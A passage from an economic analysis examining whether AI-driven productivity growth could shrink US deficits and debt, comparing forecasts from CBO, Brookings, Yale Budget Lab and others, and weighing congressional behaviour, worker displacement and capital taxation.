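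Other forecasts are much higher. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, according to a collection of published forecasts in Cunningham (2025). That would be as large as the gain from the internet boom, but the estimate covers a ten-year period that begins only after most businesses have adopted AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries whose economies are highly exposed to AI. Both estimates are for labor productivity, which includes the effect of added capital, so comparing them with Acemoglu's TFP figure somewhat overstates the difference.

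The Harvard economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, is nearly as optimistic. In July 2026 he told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that labor productivity growth could rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, but not to the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley hope for. That extra percentage point would bring GDP growth to about 2.8 percent.

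The widest range comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In their three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. The middle figure is more than Dynan and colleagues' scenario produces in ten years, and the highest has no precedent. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults about how capable and widely used AI would become. In their model, the median answers lead to roughly the middle scenario, though most people have little basis for judging how many tasks AI will take over.

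A more basic objection to all of these estimates is that they add a boost from AI to the past growth rate, which assumes that other sources of progress will continue as before. Dynan and colleagues cite research by the economist Charles Jones, who co-wrote the Anthropic paper, showing that output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, despite electricity, cars and computers. New technologies may mostly have replaced the fading contribution of older ones. If AI does the same, it could be as important as electricity and still leave growth close to its usual rate.

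### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with a record of unusual accuracy and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median person in every group expected GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year, well above CBO's 1.8 percent but below Bessent's 3 percent. Differences between the groups, including between the AI experts and the economists, were small compared with the disagreements within them.

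The survey is particularly relevant to Musk's claim because it covers robots. Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics. In Arnon's data, AI could do 75.5 percent of office and administrative tasks but only 8.9 percent of construction tasks. Karger and colleagues asked people to imagine a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this a 14 percent chance. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was growth of 3.3 percent in 2030 and 3.5 percent in 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

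That seems low for a world with such machines. In these forecasts, TFP growth does rise from 1 to 2 percent by 2030 and to 2.5 percent by 2050. But the economists also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62 to 55 percent, so part of the productivity gain would make up for lost labor. Many also doubted that businesses would adopt AI quickly, or pointed to shortages of energy and chips and to the decades earlier technologies took to raise productivity.

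They were also very unsure. On average, their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 in the rapid scenario ran from 1 to 7 percent. The low end would mean a worse debt problem than today's, and the high end is well above the growth Bessent wants. Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mostly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues found that, among experts, disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy mattered more. If so, further progress in AI will not settle the argument by itself, because someone who agrees with Musk about superintelligent robots could still reject his view of growth.

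### What the statistics show so far

Labor productivity is clearly growing faster than it did in the 2010s. Syverson puts its growth at about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5 percent. If this lasted a decade, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher than at the earlier rate. AI probably did not start the increase, which began when AI investment was still small, but Syverson thinks AI could be contributing by now. Furman estimates that AI has added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019.

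Labor productivity can show that output per hour has risen, but not why. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, attributes the rise mainly to changes in hiring. Firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, and have since let their workforces grow more slowly. Growth in hours worked later slowed most in the industries that had held on to the most workers. Output has grown at about the same pace as in 2013–2019, while annual growth in hours has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 percent to about 5 percent.

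This difference matters for the debt ratio. If firms produce the same output with fewer hours, labor productivity rises but GDP does not.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of TFP that also adjusts for how hard firms use their existing workers and equipment. CSIS reports that this measure grew by 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, similarly told Yicai that TFP did not drive the productivity gains of 2024 and 2025 and has fallen in 2026.

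These results are evidence against an AI boom so far. But 0.07 percent would mean almost no technological progress of any kind, which is hard to believe. TFP is calculated as a remainder, so mistakes in measuring output, hours or capital end up in it, and one year's figure can be badly off. It is also designed to exclude the direct effect of investment. If new data centers raise output simply because the country has more computing equipment, the gain counts as capital rather than TFP, although it still raises GDP.

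If AI is raising productivity, the industries that use it most should show the largest gains. The evidence on this conflicts:

- The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole.
- ProMarket, a publication based at the University of Chicago, carries an analysis in which the most exposed sectors are 11 percentage points more productive than before 2022. It puts the extra output at $642 billion, or about 2 percent of GDP.
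- CSIS tested six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of them predicted which industries' productivity sped up through 2024.
- Syverson found that sectors with more AI use did have larger gains, but the link was weak enough to be chance. It became much stronger without retail, which uses little AI and had a large gain.

The first two results are encouraging, but technology companies' fast growth could partly reflect layoffs after they hired too many people during the pandemic. ProMarket's estimate is also about four times Furman's. CSIS's result could instead understate AI's effect. Its industry data end in 2024 and, as CSIS acknowledges, can rule out effects big enough to move whole industries by then, but not gains within individual firms or any later effects.

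AI's effect on the economy is hard to measure partly because the national accounts have no separate entry for AI. Researchers have to infer its effect from how exposed each industry seems to be and when it began using AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles US GDP, found in its main model that AI raises productivity. The evidence was weaker when the researchers changed their assumptions about timing.

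Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, conclude in their review, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far. They think the recent acceleration in productivity mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. But they also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so one would expect a small effect on the whole economy even if AI helps its users a great deal. They think large and lasting effects are likely in the future.

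### Whether the gains are only delayed

Economists who expect a boom have an explanation for why it hasn't appeared yet. Before a firm benefits much from a new technology, it has to train workers and reorganize how it operates. National accounts treat most of this work as a cost rather than an investment, so measured productivity is too low in the early years. Later, the firm profits from improvements that the accounts never recorded as capital, so measured productivity is too high. Syverson and two co-authors call this pattern the productivity J-curve. They found that with earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade.

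In a February 2026 speech, the San Francisco Fed noted that electricity took nearly 100 years to transform the economy after Michael Faraday first generated a current. That comparison exaggerates the likely delay for AI because it counts from a laboratory discovery, and by that measure AI is already about seventy years old.

The J-curve is a good reason not to treat weak data as proof that AI will disappoint, but it is poor evidence that a boom is coming, because a technology that never raised productivity much would look the same in its early years. Korinek and colleagues similarly argue that AI's small effects on the labor market so far fit both their modest scenario and the beginning of the extreme one.

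The statistics also lag behind the technology. Carollo and colleagues released their review on November 12, 2026, but did most of the analysis in June, and the San Francisco Fed figure that CSIS cites covers only the period through March. AI has improved quickly in the meantime. Carollo and colleagues cite research showing that new models can complete longer and longer software tasks, and that better algorithms make models about three times as efficient each year. They also point to the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics about how fluids flow, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research.

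Better models will raise GDP only as firms learn to use them. Furman thinks perhaps 10 percent of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI. Most of the others have barely started, and some are less productive for now because they have hired people to experiment with it. He therefore expects productivity to keep rising even if AI stops improving.

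## How faster growth narrows the deficit

If AI speeds up growth, the government collects more tax, and its spending usually rises by less. Its existing debt also shrinks relative to national income. Most of the improvement in the budget comes from spending growing more slowly than GDP, though discussions of an AI windfall tend to focus on taxes. This makes the gain less secure than it looks, because Congress can let spending catch up at any time.

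### What an extra dollar of GDP does to the budget

CBO projects that revenue will be 17.8 percent of GDP in 2036, so an extra dollar of GDP should bring the Treasury about 18 cents. It would bring less if AI shifted income from wages to more lightly taxed capital. The Brookings paper uses a similar rule, which Pringle quotes: revenue in most countries eventually grows almost in proportion to the economy.

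Revenue might even grow slightly faster than GDP. The income tax takes a larger share of higher incomes, and its brackets rise no faster than prices, so people whose pay outpaces inflation gradually move into higher brackets. But the effect is tiny. Dynan and colleagues cite a CBO estimate that adding half a percentage point to annual growth in total factor productivity would raise revenue by 0.14 percent of GDP after three decades.

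If revenue stays at about 18 percent of GDP, faster growth lowers the deficit as a share of GDP only if some spending grows more slowly than the economy. If revenue, spending and GDP all rise by 10 percent, the deficit also rises by 10 percent, and its share of GDP stays the same.

The table shows how CBO's projections for 2036 would change if GDP were 10 percent larger, roughly what one extra percentage point of growth a year would add over a decade. Interest payments stay the same in dollars.

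| Share of GDP in 2036 | CBO baseline | GDP 10% larger, program spending unchanged in dollars | GDP 10% larger, program spending also 10% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.8% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Program spending | 19.8% | 18.0% | 19.8% |
| Net interest | 4.6% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Deficit | 6.7% | 4.4% | 6.3% |

If program spending stays the same in dollars, the deficit falls by more than 2 percent of GDP. If it grows with GDP, the deficit falls by only about 0.4 percent of GDP and is $100 billion larger in dollars. The government spends more on programs than it collects in revenue, so adding 10 percent to both widens the gap.

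Faster growth shrinks existing debt as a share of GDP. If GDP were 10 percent larger in 2036, debt would be 109 percent of GDP instead of 120 percent, even if Congress saved none of the new revenue. Interest on that debt would also be a smaller share of GDP, unless faster growth pushed interest rates up.

### The conventional shock

The Brookings paper's conventional shock improves the budget much more than either case in the table. According to Bove, it reduces the 2036 deficit by about $2.2 trillion, or almost 5 percent of GDP. It also turns the primary deficit into a surplus.

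Harris and colleagues also describe this as a fall from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent, which is a drop of four points rather than almost five. The difference comes from the starting point. The deficit is about 6 percent of GDP now, but in CBO's baseline it grows to 6.7 percent, or $3.1 trillion, by 2036, and the boom reduces this future deficit. CBO's figures imply a GDP of about $46.7 trillion in 2036, so the $2.2 trillion reduction is 4.7 percent of GDP, which leaves a deficit of 2 percent.

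The government would then still borrow about $900 billion a year, with enough tax revenue to pay for all its programs and roughly half its interest. The ratio of debt to GDP would fall, because with debt about equal to GDP and nominal growth of 4 percent, any deficit below about 3.8 percent of GDP lowers the ratio. If this boom were AI's only effect, Musk would be right that AI could solve the debt in the sense that economists usually care about.

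CBO's rules of thumb give a rough idea of how big a boom this would take. In the 2024 edition of CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, productivity growth 0.1 percentage points slower than expected adds $71 billion to the deficit after ten years, and growth 0.1 points faster would shrink it by about as much. The smallest and largest effects in the 2026 edition are both about 17 percent bigger than in 2024, so the equivalent figure for 2036 is probably about $83 billion.

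This agrees closely with an estimate in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget* (Riedl, 2026). Jessica Riedl, a Brookings fellow writing in the magazine Reason, calculates that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year, about the size of the internet boom, would bring in $834 billion in 2036. At that rate, a $2.2 trillion improvement would take about 2.6 extra points every year for a decade. That is more than twice the boost of 1995 to 2005, and it would put GDP growth well over 4 percent. The 2.6-point figure is only approximate because CBO designed its rules for small changes.

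The Brookings shock could instead be about as large as the internet boom, but the budget would then have to respond much more strongly than CBO expects. If GDP were 10 percent larger, the government would collect about $830 billion more in tax. It might save another $350 billion in interest because it had borrowed less over the decade. Program spending would still have to fall by about $1 trillion, or 11 percent of the amount planned for 2036.

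Health care is the most likely source of large savings. Harris and colleagues argue that the sector is inefficient enough for a productivity shock to bring real savings, and Bove notes that administration makes up a quarter of its costs. A quarter of CBO's projected 2036 costs for the major federal health programs is a little under $800 billion, so even eliminating all administrative costs would not save $1 trillion. Riedl also doubts that the government would receive most of the savings, since health providers and insurers kept much of the benefit of earlier efficiency gains.

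AI could make the rest of the government cheaper to run, but the savings would be small. Riedl suggests that cutting a tenth of the civilian workforce would save $30 billion a year, and that better detection of fraud and mistaken payments might save $20 billion to $50 billion. Together, these savings would be less than 0.2 percent of GDP in 2036. Riedl expects the cost of installing the new systems to offset them for about a decade.

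The conventional shock therefore seems to need either much faster growth than the internet brought or very large savings on programs. The Brookings paper starts from assumptions that favor the techno-optimists, though it is known as a rebuttal of them.

### Why spending would lag behind GDP

Dynan and colleagues, including Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, explain in more detail where the gain comes from. In the first of their four scenarios, AI adds half a percentage point to annual TFP growth in business. This scenario is the most favorable to workers. Wages and capital income rise in proportion, and nobody loses a job to AI.

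The Brookings paper takes the changes CBO found in 2025 when it modeled faster productivity growth and applies them to CBO's latest thirty-year projection. Debt in 2056 is then about 136 percent of GDP instead of 175 percent, a difference of 39 percentage points. That offsets roughly half of the rise CBO projects, so the debt ratio still climbs by about 35 points from today.

Of the 39 points, 30 come from lower noninterest spending relative to GDP. Higher revenue contributes only 2. The remaining 7 are the net effect of faster growth, which shrinks existing debt relative to GDP, and higher interest rates, which make it more expensive. (If interest rates didn't rise at all, debt would be another 12 points lower.)

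Spending lags for different reasons in different programs:

- **Social Security.** A new retiree's benefit depends on past wages across the economy, so it rises one for one with productivity. After that, it rises only with prices. Suppose the average recipient retired ten years ago and AI has since made wages grow half a point faster each year. The benefit buys as much as it would have without AI, but it is about 5 percent lower relative to wages.
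- **Medicare.** CBO assumes that spending per patient eventually grows with GDP per person, plus an extra amount because health costs tend to rise faster than incomes. But when it models faster growth, it leaves Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years.
- **Medicaid and children's health insurance.** CBO treats these programs for people with low incomes in much the same way. They lag slightly more than Medicare because growth lifts some people out of poverty, and they no longer qualify.
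- **Other benefits.** CBO assumes that growth has no effect on food assistance, veterans' benefits or subsidies for private health insurance. Dynan and colleagues think this slightly overstates spending, since fewer people would qualify for food assistance and insurance subsidies.
- **Discretionary spending.** In its model of faster growth, CBO assumes that the money Congress approves each year, for defense, research, education and much else, doesn't respond at all. Dynan and colleagues find that implausible over thirty years. They let it rise with inflation for a decade and then, after a transition, with GDP. It still falls from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056, compared with 4.0 percent under CBO's method.

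An earlier CBO projection showed a somewhat larger gain. *CBO's Alternative Long-Term Budget Projections*, a summary by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, reports that productivity growth half a percentage point faster would have left debt at 137 percent of GDP in 2053 instead of 181 percent. The stricter treatment of discretionary spending probably explains part of the gap between this 44-point difference and the 39-point one.

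Kent Smetters of the Penn Wharton Budget Model expects spending to lag less. In Reuters' *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*, he argues that faster growth would do little to restrain Social Security spending, because initial benefits rise with average wages. He also points out that the government has to pay its own workers more when private employers do. He expects AI to have only a tiny effect on US debt over the next decade.

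Smetters is right about new retirees, who gradually replace the old ones. But Social Security spending would still lag behind wages for as long as the faster wage growth lasted, because every retiree's benefit stops following wages at some point. His argument about government pay is harder to answer. If teachers, soldiers and scientists get raises that keep up with wages elsewhere, a budget that rises only with prices will cover fewer of them each year.

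In a model described in the Washington Examiner, higher productivity makes the deficit worse. As people get richer, they want more health care, and its price rises because the health sector doesn't become more efficient along with the rest of the economy. The extra health spending and higher interest payments exceed the extra tax revenue. This is possible, but spending or interest costs would have to respond much more strongly to growth than CBO assumes. In the table above, the deficit still falls slightly as a share of GDP when program spending grows as fast as the economy. For it to rise, program spending would have to grow faster than the economy, or interest costs would have to rise sharply.

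CBO's assumption about Medicare probably errs in the other direction, so estimates of the gain by 2036 that rely on it are likely to be somewhat too high. Hospitals compete with other employers for staff, so ten years of faster wage growth would probably raise their costs.

### Whether Congress would let spending lag

Dynan and colleagues warn that the gain may be "at least partly illusory." Their estimate assumes that Congress would let the government shrink relative to the economy for thirty years. Retirees' incomes would fall behind workers', and some poor families would lose benefits as their incomes rose, even though they would still be poor by the standards of a richer country. Spending on roads, schools and the military would fall as a share of national income, and most people would pay a slightly higher share of their income in tax.

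Congress has not usually allowed this. Over the past sixty years, revenue, nondefense discretionary spending, and spending on benefit programs other than Social Security and the major health programs have shown no trend relative to GDP. Defense spending has shown no trend for thirty years. If lawmakers kept all program spending at the share of GDP in CBO's baseline, the 30-point gain would disappear. If they also returned the extra tax revenue, only 7 of the 39 points would remain, and debt would reach about 168 percent of GDP.

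The Social Security part of the deficit reduction from faster growth is fairly secure, because benefits are tied to prices after retirement unless Congress changes the law. The discretionary spending part is the least secure, because Congress votes on that spending every year and would have to keep choosing restraint.

Even without an AI boom, CBO projects that discretionary spending will fall from 5.9 percent of GDP in 2026 to 4.8 percent in 2036. If GDP were 10 percent larger and Congress kept discretionary spending at 5.9 percent, that spending would be about $790 billion higher in 2036 than CBO projects. The increase would offset nearly all of the $834 billion in Riedl's estimate. Holding spending at 5.9 percent would add around $500 billion even without AI, but Congress might find it easier to spend the money in a boom.

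A richer country could reasonably let some programs shrink relative to GDP, because those programs could still provide as much as before. People with higher incomes might also mind taxes less. Dynan and colleagues are skeptical, because median personal income, adjusted for inflation, is more than 50 percent higher than fifty years ago, yet the public still has little desire for higher taxes or lower benefits.

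### What happened to the surpluses of the 1990s

The internet boom is the best recent test of whether Congress saves the extra revenue from growth. It brought the government far more revenue than CBO's models would predict. Bove cites earlier Brookings research that found annual revenue rose by 2.2 percent of GDP. The largest contribution came from taxes on capital gains, the profits from selling shares and other assets. CBO expects thirty years of slightly faster TFP growth to raise revenue by only 0.14 percent of GDP.

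One reason for the difference is that productivity models don't usually include a stock market boom. An AI boom could produce a similar surge in capital gains, and the taxes on those gains would help the budget. The estimates by Riedl and by Dynan and colleagues mostly leave this revenue out. But it is unusually fragile, because it falls when share prices do.

Tax increases in 1990 and 1993 also raised revenue. Third Way's tally of the decade's savings covers three laws that included these increases, so it overlaps with the revenue boom and can't simply be added to it. From 1990, Congress limited its ability to spend the extra revenue by capping discretionary spending and requiring lawmakers to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. Lower defense spending also helped, and the government ran surpluses from fiscal 1998 to 2001.

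In January 2001, CBO projected that surpluses would total $5.6 trillion over the next ten years. Congress passed a large tax cut that May and another in 2003. A recession and a fall in the stock market also reduced revenue, and spending rose after the attacks of September 11. By fiscal 2002, the government was back in deficit, and the rules that had restrained Congress expired the same year.

Tax cuts seem to have done more lasting damage to the budget than increased spending. In testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, Gimbel (2026) compared later budgets with CBO's projections from 2000 and 2001. The government spent more than CBO had expected, but mostly on temporary measures that have since ended. Revenue has fallen well short of the projections after repeated tax cuts. Much of the current interest bill comes from the debt that has built up since then.

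Congress saved part of the gain in the 1990s, while deficits were still large and its own rules made saving easier. It became much less careful once a surplus appeared. An AI boom might have the same effect without producing a surplus, because lawmakers could cut taxes as soon as forecasts improved.

Congress's recent behavior is not encouraging. According to CBO (2026), the 2025 budget law increased projected deficits by $4.7 trillion over ten years. By CBO's 2024 rule of thumb, an extra percentage point of productivity growth, a boom as large as that of the 1990s, would reduce deficits by only about $3 trillion over a similar period. Elmendorf told the news service The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with how AI will affect taxes and spending.

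The Brookings paper's five offsets include no tax cuts, and only the defense offset is mainly a decision to spend more. The paper's conclusion would have been more pessimistic if the economists had added a sixth offset for how Congress responds to good budget news, which is to cut taxes or spend more. This isn't quite an objection to the claim that AI could pay for the debt, because the money would exist and lawmakers would have chosen to use it for something else.

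### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of how much AI could improve the budget range from almost nothing to nearly 5 percent of GDP. They use different measures, so the table gives the starting point for each.

| Estimate | Size of the shock | Year | Result | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues, conventional shock | "Once-in-a-generation"; no growth rate in the summary | 2036 | Deficit lower by $2.2 trillion, or almost 5% of GDP | Deficit of 6.7% of GDP |
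| Riedl | 1 point of productivity growth a year | 2036 | Revenue higher by $834 billion, or 1.8% of GDP | Deficit of $4.4 trillion |
| Third Way, using Penn Wharton's productivity estimates | TFP growth higher by up to 0.2 points a year | 2035 | Deficit lower by 0.3% of GDP | Deficit of 5.8% of GDP |
| OECD | Productivity surge that raises employment; size not given | 2036 | Debt ratio lower by 10 points | Debt ratio of about 150%, for all OECD countries |
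| Dynan and colleagues, first scenario | 0.5 points of business TFP growth a year | 2056 | Debt ratio lower by 39 points | Debt ratio of 175% |

The figure of 0.3 percent comes from *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller 2026), a memo for Third Way, rather than from the Penn Wharton Budget Model itself. Gaudette and Moller calculated it by applying CBO's rules of thumb to Arnon's estimates of productivity growth. They also find that AI would lower debt by about $435 billion by 2035 and make GDP 1.9 percent larger. A footnote puts the effect on the deficit at only 0.1 percent of GDP, but 0.3 percent fits better with their other two figures.

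Riedl's estimate of the budget gain is about six times Gaudette and Moller's, and nearly all of the difference comes from how much extra GDP each assumes. Riedl's extra percentage point of growth a year makes GDP about 10 percent larger after a decade, about five times the gain that Gaudette and Moller assume. In both estimates, each 1 percent added to GDP improves the budget by 0.15 to 0.2 percent of GDP. Gaudette and Moller also cite a Yale Budget Lab estimate close to Riedl's, a budget gain of 1.6 percent of GDP before any harm to the labor market.

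The Brookings result would fit this pattern only if GDP were more than a quarter larger by 2036. Otherwise, Harris and colleagues must expect the budget to respond much more strongly to growth than the others expect. The OECD's estimate looks modest by comparison. If GDP were 7 percent larger, a debt ratio of 150 percent would fall to 140 percent even if deficits didn't shrink.

The choice of baseline affects the dollar gain less than it affects the gain's share of the deficit. Riedl's $834 billion is about a fifth of the $4.4 trillion deficit that Riedl expects in 2036 under current policies. It would be more than a quarter of the $3.1 trillion deficit in CBO's current-law baseline. The two baselines differ by $1.3 trillion, so Congress's decisions on taxes and spending could affect the 2036 deficit more than a boom as large as the one in the 1990s.

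Gaudette and Moller compare their result with a future without AI, but CBO's baseline already includes an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual total factor productivity growth from AI. Arnon's estimates of that extra growth average about 0.15 points over the decade. So roughly two-thirds of the benefit is already included in the $3.1 trillion deficit that CBO projects for 2036, and subtracting it again would count it twice.

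Economists can be optimistic about AI and still expect as much debt as CBO does if they start from a gloomier baseline. Kevin Khang of the investment company Vanguard told Reuters that AI would most likely raise US growth to an average of 3 percent through 2040. He expects debt of around 120 percent of GDP by the late 2030s in that case, and 180 percent if AI falls short of expectations. CBO projects debt of 120 percent in 2036 with growth of only 1.8 percent.

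CBO's baseline may now be too optimistic, because it predates the Supreme Court's ruling against many of the tariffs. Bloomberg Government's *CBO Chief Says Tariff Changes May Boost Deficit $1.1 Trillion* (2026) reports CBO chief Phillip Swagel's estimate that changes in tariff policy could add $1.1 trillion to deficits over ten years. By CBO's 2024 rule of thumb, offsetting that increase would take more than a third of a percentage point of extra productivity growth every year.

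## Lower wage income and displaced workers

Two of the offsets in the Brookings paper concern work, and they can occur together or separately. If AI moves income from wages to capital, the average tax rate falls, because the government taxes capital more lightly than wages. If AI pushes people out of work, they pay less tax and more of them claim benefits.

Suppose 100 workers earn $60,000 each, or $6 million in all, and the owners of capital earn $4 million. AI then raises total income from $10 million to $11 million. If everyone keeps their job at the same pay and the owners get the whole gain, labor's share of income falls from 60 to about 55 percent, but nobody needs benefits. If instead ten workers lose their jobs and the other ninety get raises to about $73,300, wages come to $6.6 million and labor's share stays at 60 percent. The government would probably collect more tax than before,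 since the raises push people into higher brackets, but ten people might need support.

Harris and colleagues describe the second offset only as higher spending on income support, while Bove also counts the income and payroll taxes that departing workers stop paying. Adding all of those taxes to the cost of the shift toward capital would count some of the lost revenue twice. When a company replaces an employee with software, part of the old salary becomes profit, and the Treasury loses only the difference between the tax on the salary and the tax on the profit.

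### Six million fewer workers

In the Brookings paper's disruptive scenarios, the share of adults in the labor force falls by 3 percent, which Bove describes as roughly 6 million fewer people working by 2036. The effect would be similar to that of the COVID-19 pandemic, but most likely permanent. Millions more people would enroll in disability programs and SNAP, the main food assistance program.

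"3 percent" could mean 3 percent of the labor force or 3 percentage points of the participation rate. Dynan and colleagues put the labor force at about 170 million, which implies about 274 million adults at the current participation rate of about 62 percent. Three percent of the labor force is 5.1 million people, and three points of participation is 8.2 million. Population growth to 2036 would raise both numbers a little, so the head count of 6 million fits the first reading better. The comparison with the pandemic fits the second better, because participation fell by about three points in the spring of 2020. The head count is probably the better guide, since it presumably comes from the model and the comparison is loose. It implies that the participation rate falls by about two points.

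Dynan and colleagues' figures have a similar problem. In one of their scenarios, unemployment rises by one percentage point and participation falls by one point, which they count as 2 percent of the labor force, or 3 million people. But the participation rate is a share of all adults, not of the labor force, so a one-point fall is 2.7 million people by itself, and the total is more than 4 million. Their most disruptive scenario would likewise reduce the number of workers by about 8 percent, not the 6 percent they report.

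Supporting 6 million people would use up little of the $2.2 trillion gain from the conventional shock unless Congress became much more generous. In May 2026 the Yale Budget Lab tested support of $5,500 a year per person, about what the government spends per unemployed worker, and $42,400, about what it spends per retiree (Angelo, 2026, *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*). Supporting 6 million people at those levels would cost $33 billion or $254 billion a year. Current law is closer to the lower figure. A laid-off worker generally gets about half of their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Wage insurance, which topped up the pay of some older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade and took lower-paid ones, is closed to anyone laid off after June 2022.

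The lost taxes depend on whether anything replaces the workers' output. Pay and benefits average a little over $90,000 a year per member of the labor force, and the average federal tax rate is 20.6 percent. If 6 million average workers stopped producing, the government would lose about $115 billion a year at today's pay. If machines did the same work and their owners paid 15 percent tax on the income, the government would lose about $30 billion a year. The loss would be smaller in either case if the displaced workers earned less than average.

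Riedl expects worker displacement to offset 15 to 40 percent of the new revenue from an AI boom, or about $250 billion a year by 2036. That is more than the government would lose in taxes and pay in benefits under current law if 6 million people lost their jobs, but the estimate is plausible if more people lose their jobs or Congress expands their benefits.

The most expensive response would be a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, over twice the gain from the conventional shock.

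### The Yale Budget Lab's test of support for workers

The Yale Budget Lab's May analysis starts from a median forecast by economists that labor productivity will grow 2.5 percent a year until 2030, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) gives the debt ratio in each case:

| Case | Debt in 2035 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
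| No AI productivity surge | 118 |
| Surge, with full employment | 100.3 |
| Surge, people leave the workforce, support of $5,500 each | about 108 |
| Surge, people leave the workforce, support of about $42,000 each | 112 |

With full employment, the deficit in 2035 is 3.7 percent of GDP instead of 6.2 percent, and the debt ratio stabilizes near its current level. In both cases with displaced workers, the ratio keeps rising, though more slowly than it would without AI.

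Angelo concludes that AI could stop the debt ratio from rising only if the government gave displaced workers no additional support. In Axios' description of the best case, workers instead move gradually into new jobs, so few need support. The numbers fit Axios' description better. Raising support from $5,500 to about $42,000 a person adds four percentage points to the debt ratio, or roughly $1.8 trillion, which would pay for the increase for about 5 million people a year over ten years. Giving those people $5,500 a year would cost about $270 billion in total, or 0.6 percent of GDP in 2035.

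If Congress gave displaced workers no aid, debt would still be a little over 107 percent of GDP. That is seven points above the best case, and most of the difference must come from lost output and lost tax revenue. Withholding aid would therefore reduce the debt far less than keeping those workers employed would.

Gaudette and Moller report that, in the lab's results, displacement cuts the improvement in the deficit from 1.6 to 0.8 percent of GDP. In Axios' figures, the improvement before displacement is 2.5 percent. Lower interest payments could explain much of the gap, because debt 18 points lower would save the government around 0.7 percent of GDP a year. The two accounts are roughly consistent on the effect of displacement. In Axios' figures, the surge lowers the debt ratio by about 18 points with full employment, 10 with cheap support for displaced workers and 6 with generous support.

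### Why inequality raises revenue in Dynan and colleagues' model

Dynan and colleagues separate the shift toward capital from other changes in who receives income. They start with a scenario in which AI raises everyone's income by the same percentage, which lowers debt in 2056 by 39 percent of GDP. They then keep growth the same but give all the extra income to the richest fifth of households, without changing the split between wages and capital. This lowers debt by 49 percent of GDP.

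Debt falls further because richer people pay higher tax rates. The average federal tax rate is 20.6 percent for all households and 25.9 percent for the top fifth, so an extra dollar going to the top fifth brings in about 26 cents instead of 21. Two things reduce this gain. High earners pay no Social Security tax on wages above a cap. More people also stay poor enough for Medicaid, and Dynan and colleagues assume that the program's savings from growth are a third smaller.

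This result assumes current tax law, which Congress might change. Four-fifths of households would gain nothing from thirty years of faster growth, so Dynan and colleagues expect considerable public pressure to share the gains more widely. Doing so could easily cost more than ten points of GDP over three decades.

The Brookings paper then adds job losses, with unemployment one percentage point higher and participation one point lower. The estimate remains 49 points, but only because it assumes that the remaining workers make up the lost labor, perhaps by working longer hours, and leaves out additional benefit claims. If the lost labor reduced GDP, debt would fall by less. The result is therefore poor evidence that large job losses would not hurt the budget.

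### Capital income and the 15 percent rate

In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, AI adds one percentage point to annual TFP growth and makes GDP 35 percent larger after thirty years. Unemployment gradually rises by two percentage points and labor force participation falls by four. All the additional income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth, while people who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without AI.

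The top tax rates don't make clear why capital is taxed at a lower rate than wages. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) lists a top rate of 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. A shareholder can bear both the corporate tax and the capital gains tax. A 21 percent tax on profits followed by a 23.8 percent tax on the remainder gives a combined rate of almost 40 percent, higher than the top rate on wages.

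Most owners pay far less in practice. They owe capital gains tax only when they sell, and their heirs never owe it on gains from before the inheritance. Retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which have tax advantages, hold a large share of the country's capital. Companies can also deduct the cost of new equipment quickly. Dynan and colleagues take account of these rules in several steps:

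```
new investment: about 10%, a mix of equipment (6%) and structures (21%)
older assets and unusually high profits: 1 − (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.21) ≈ 28%
half of each: (10% + 28%) / 2 = 19%
allowing for tax evasion: 15%
```

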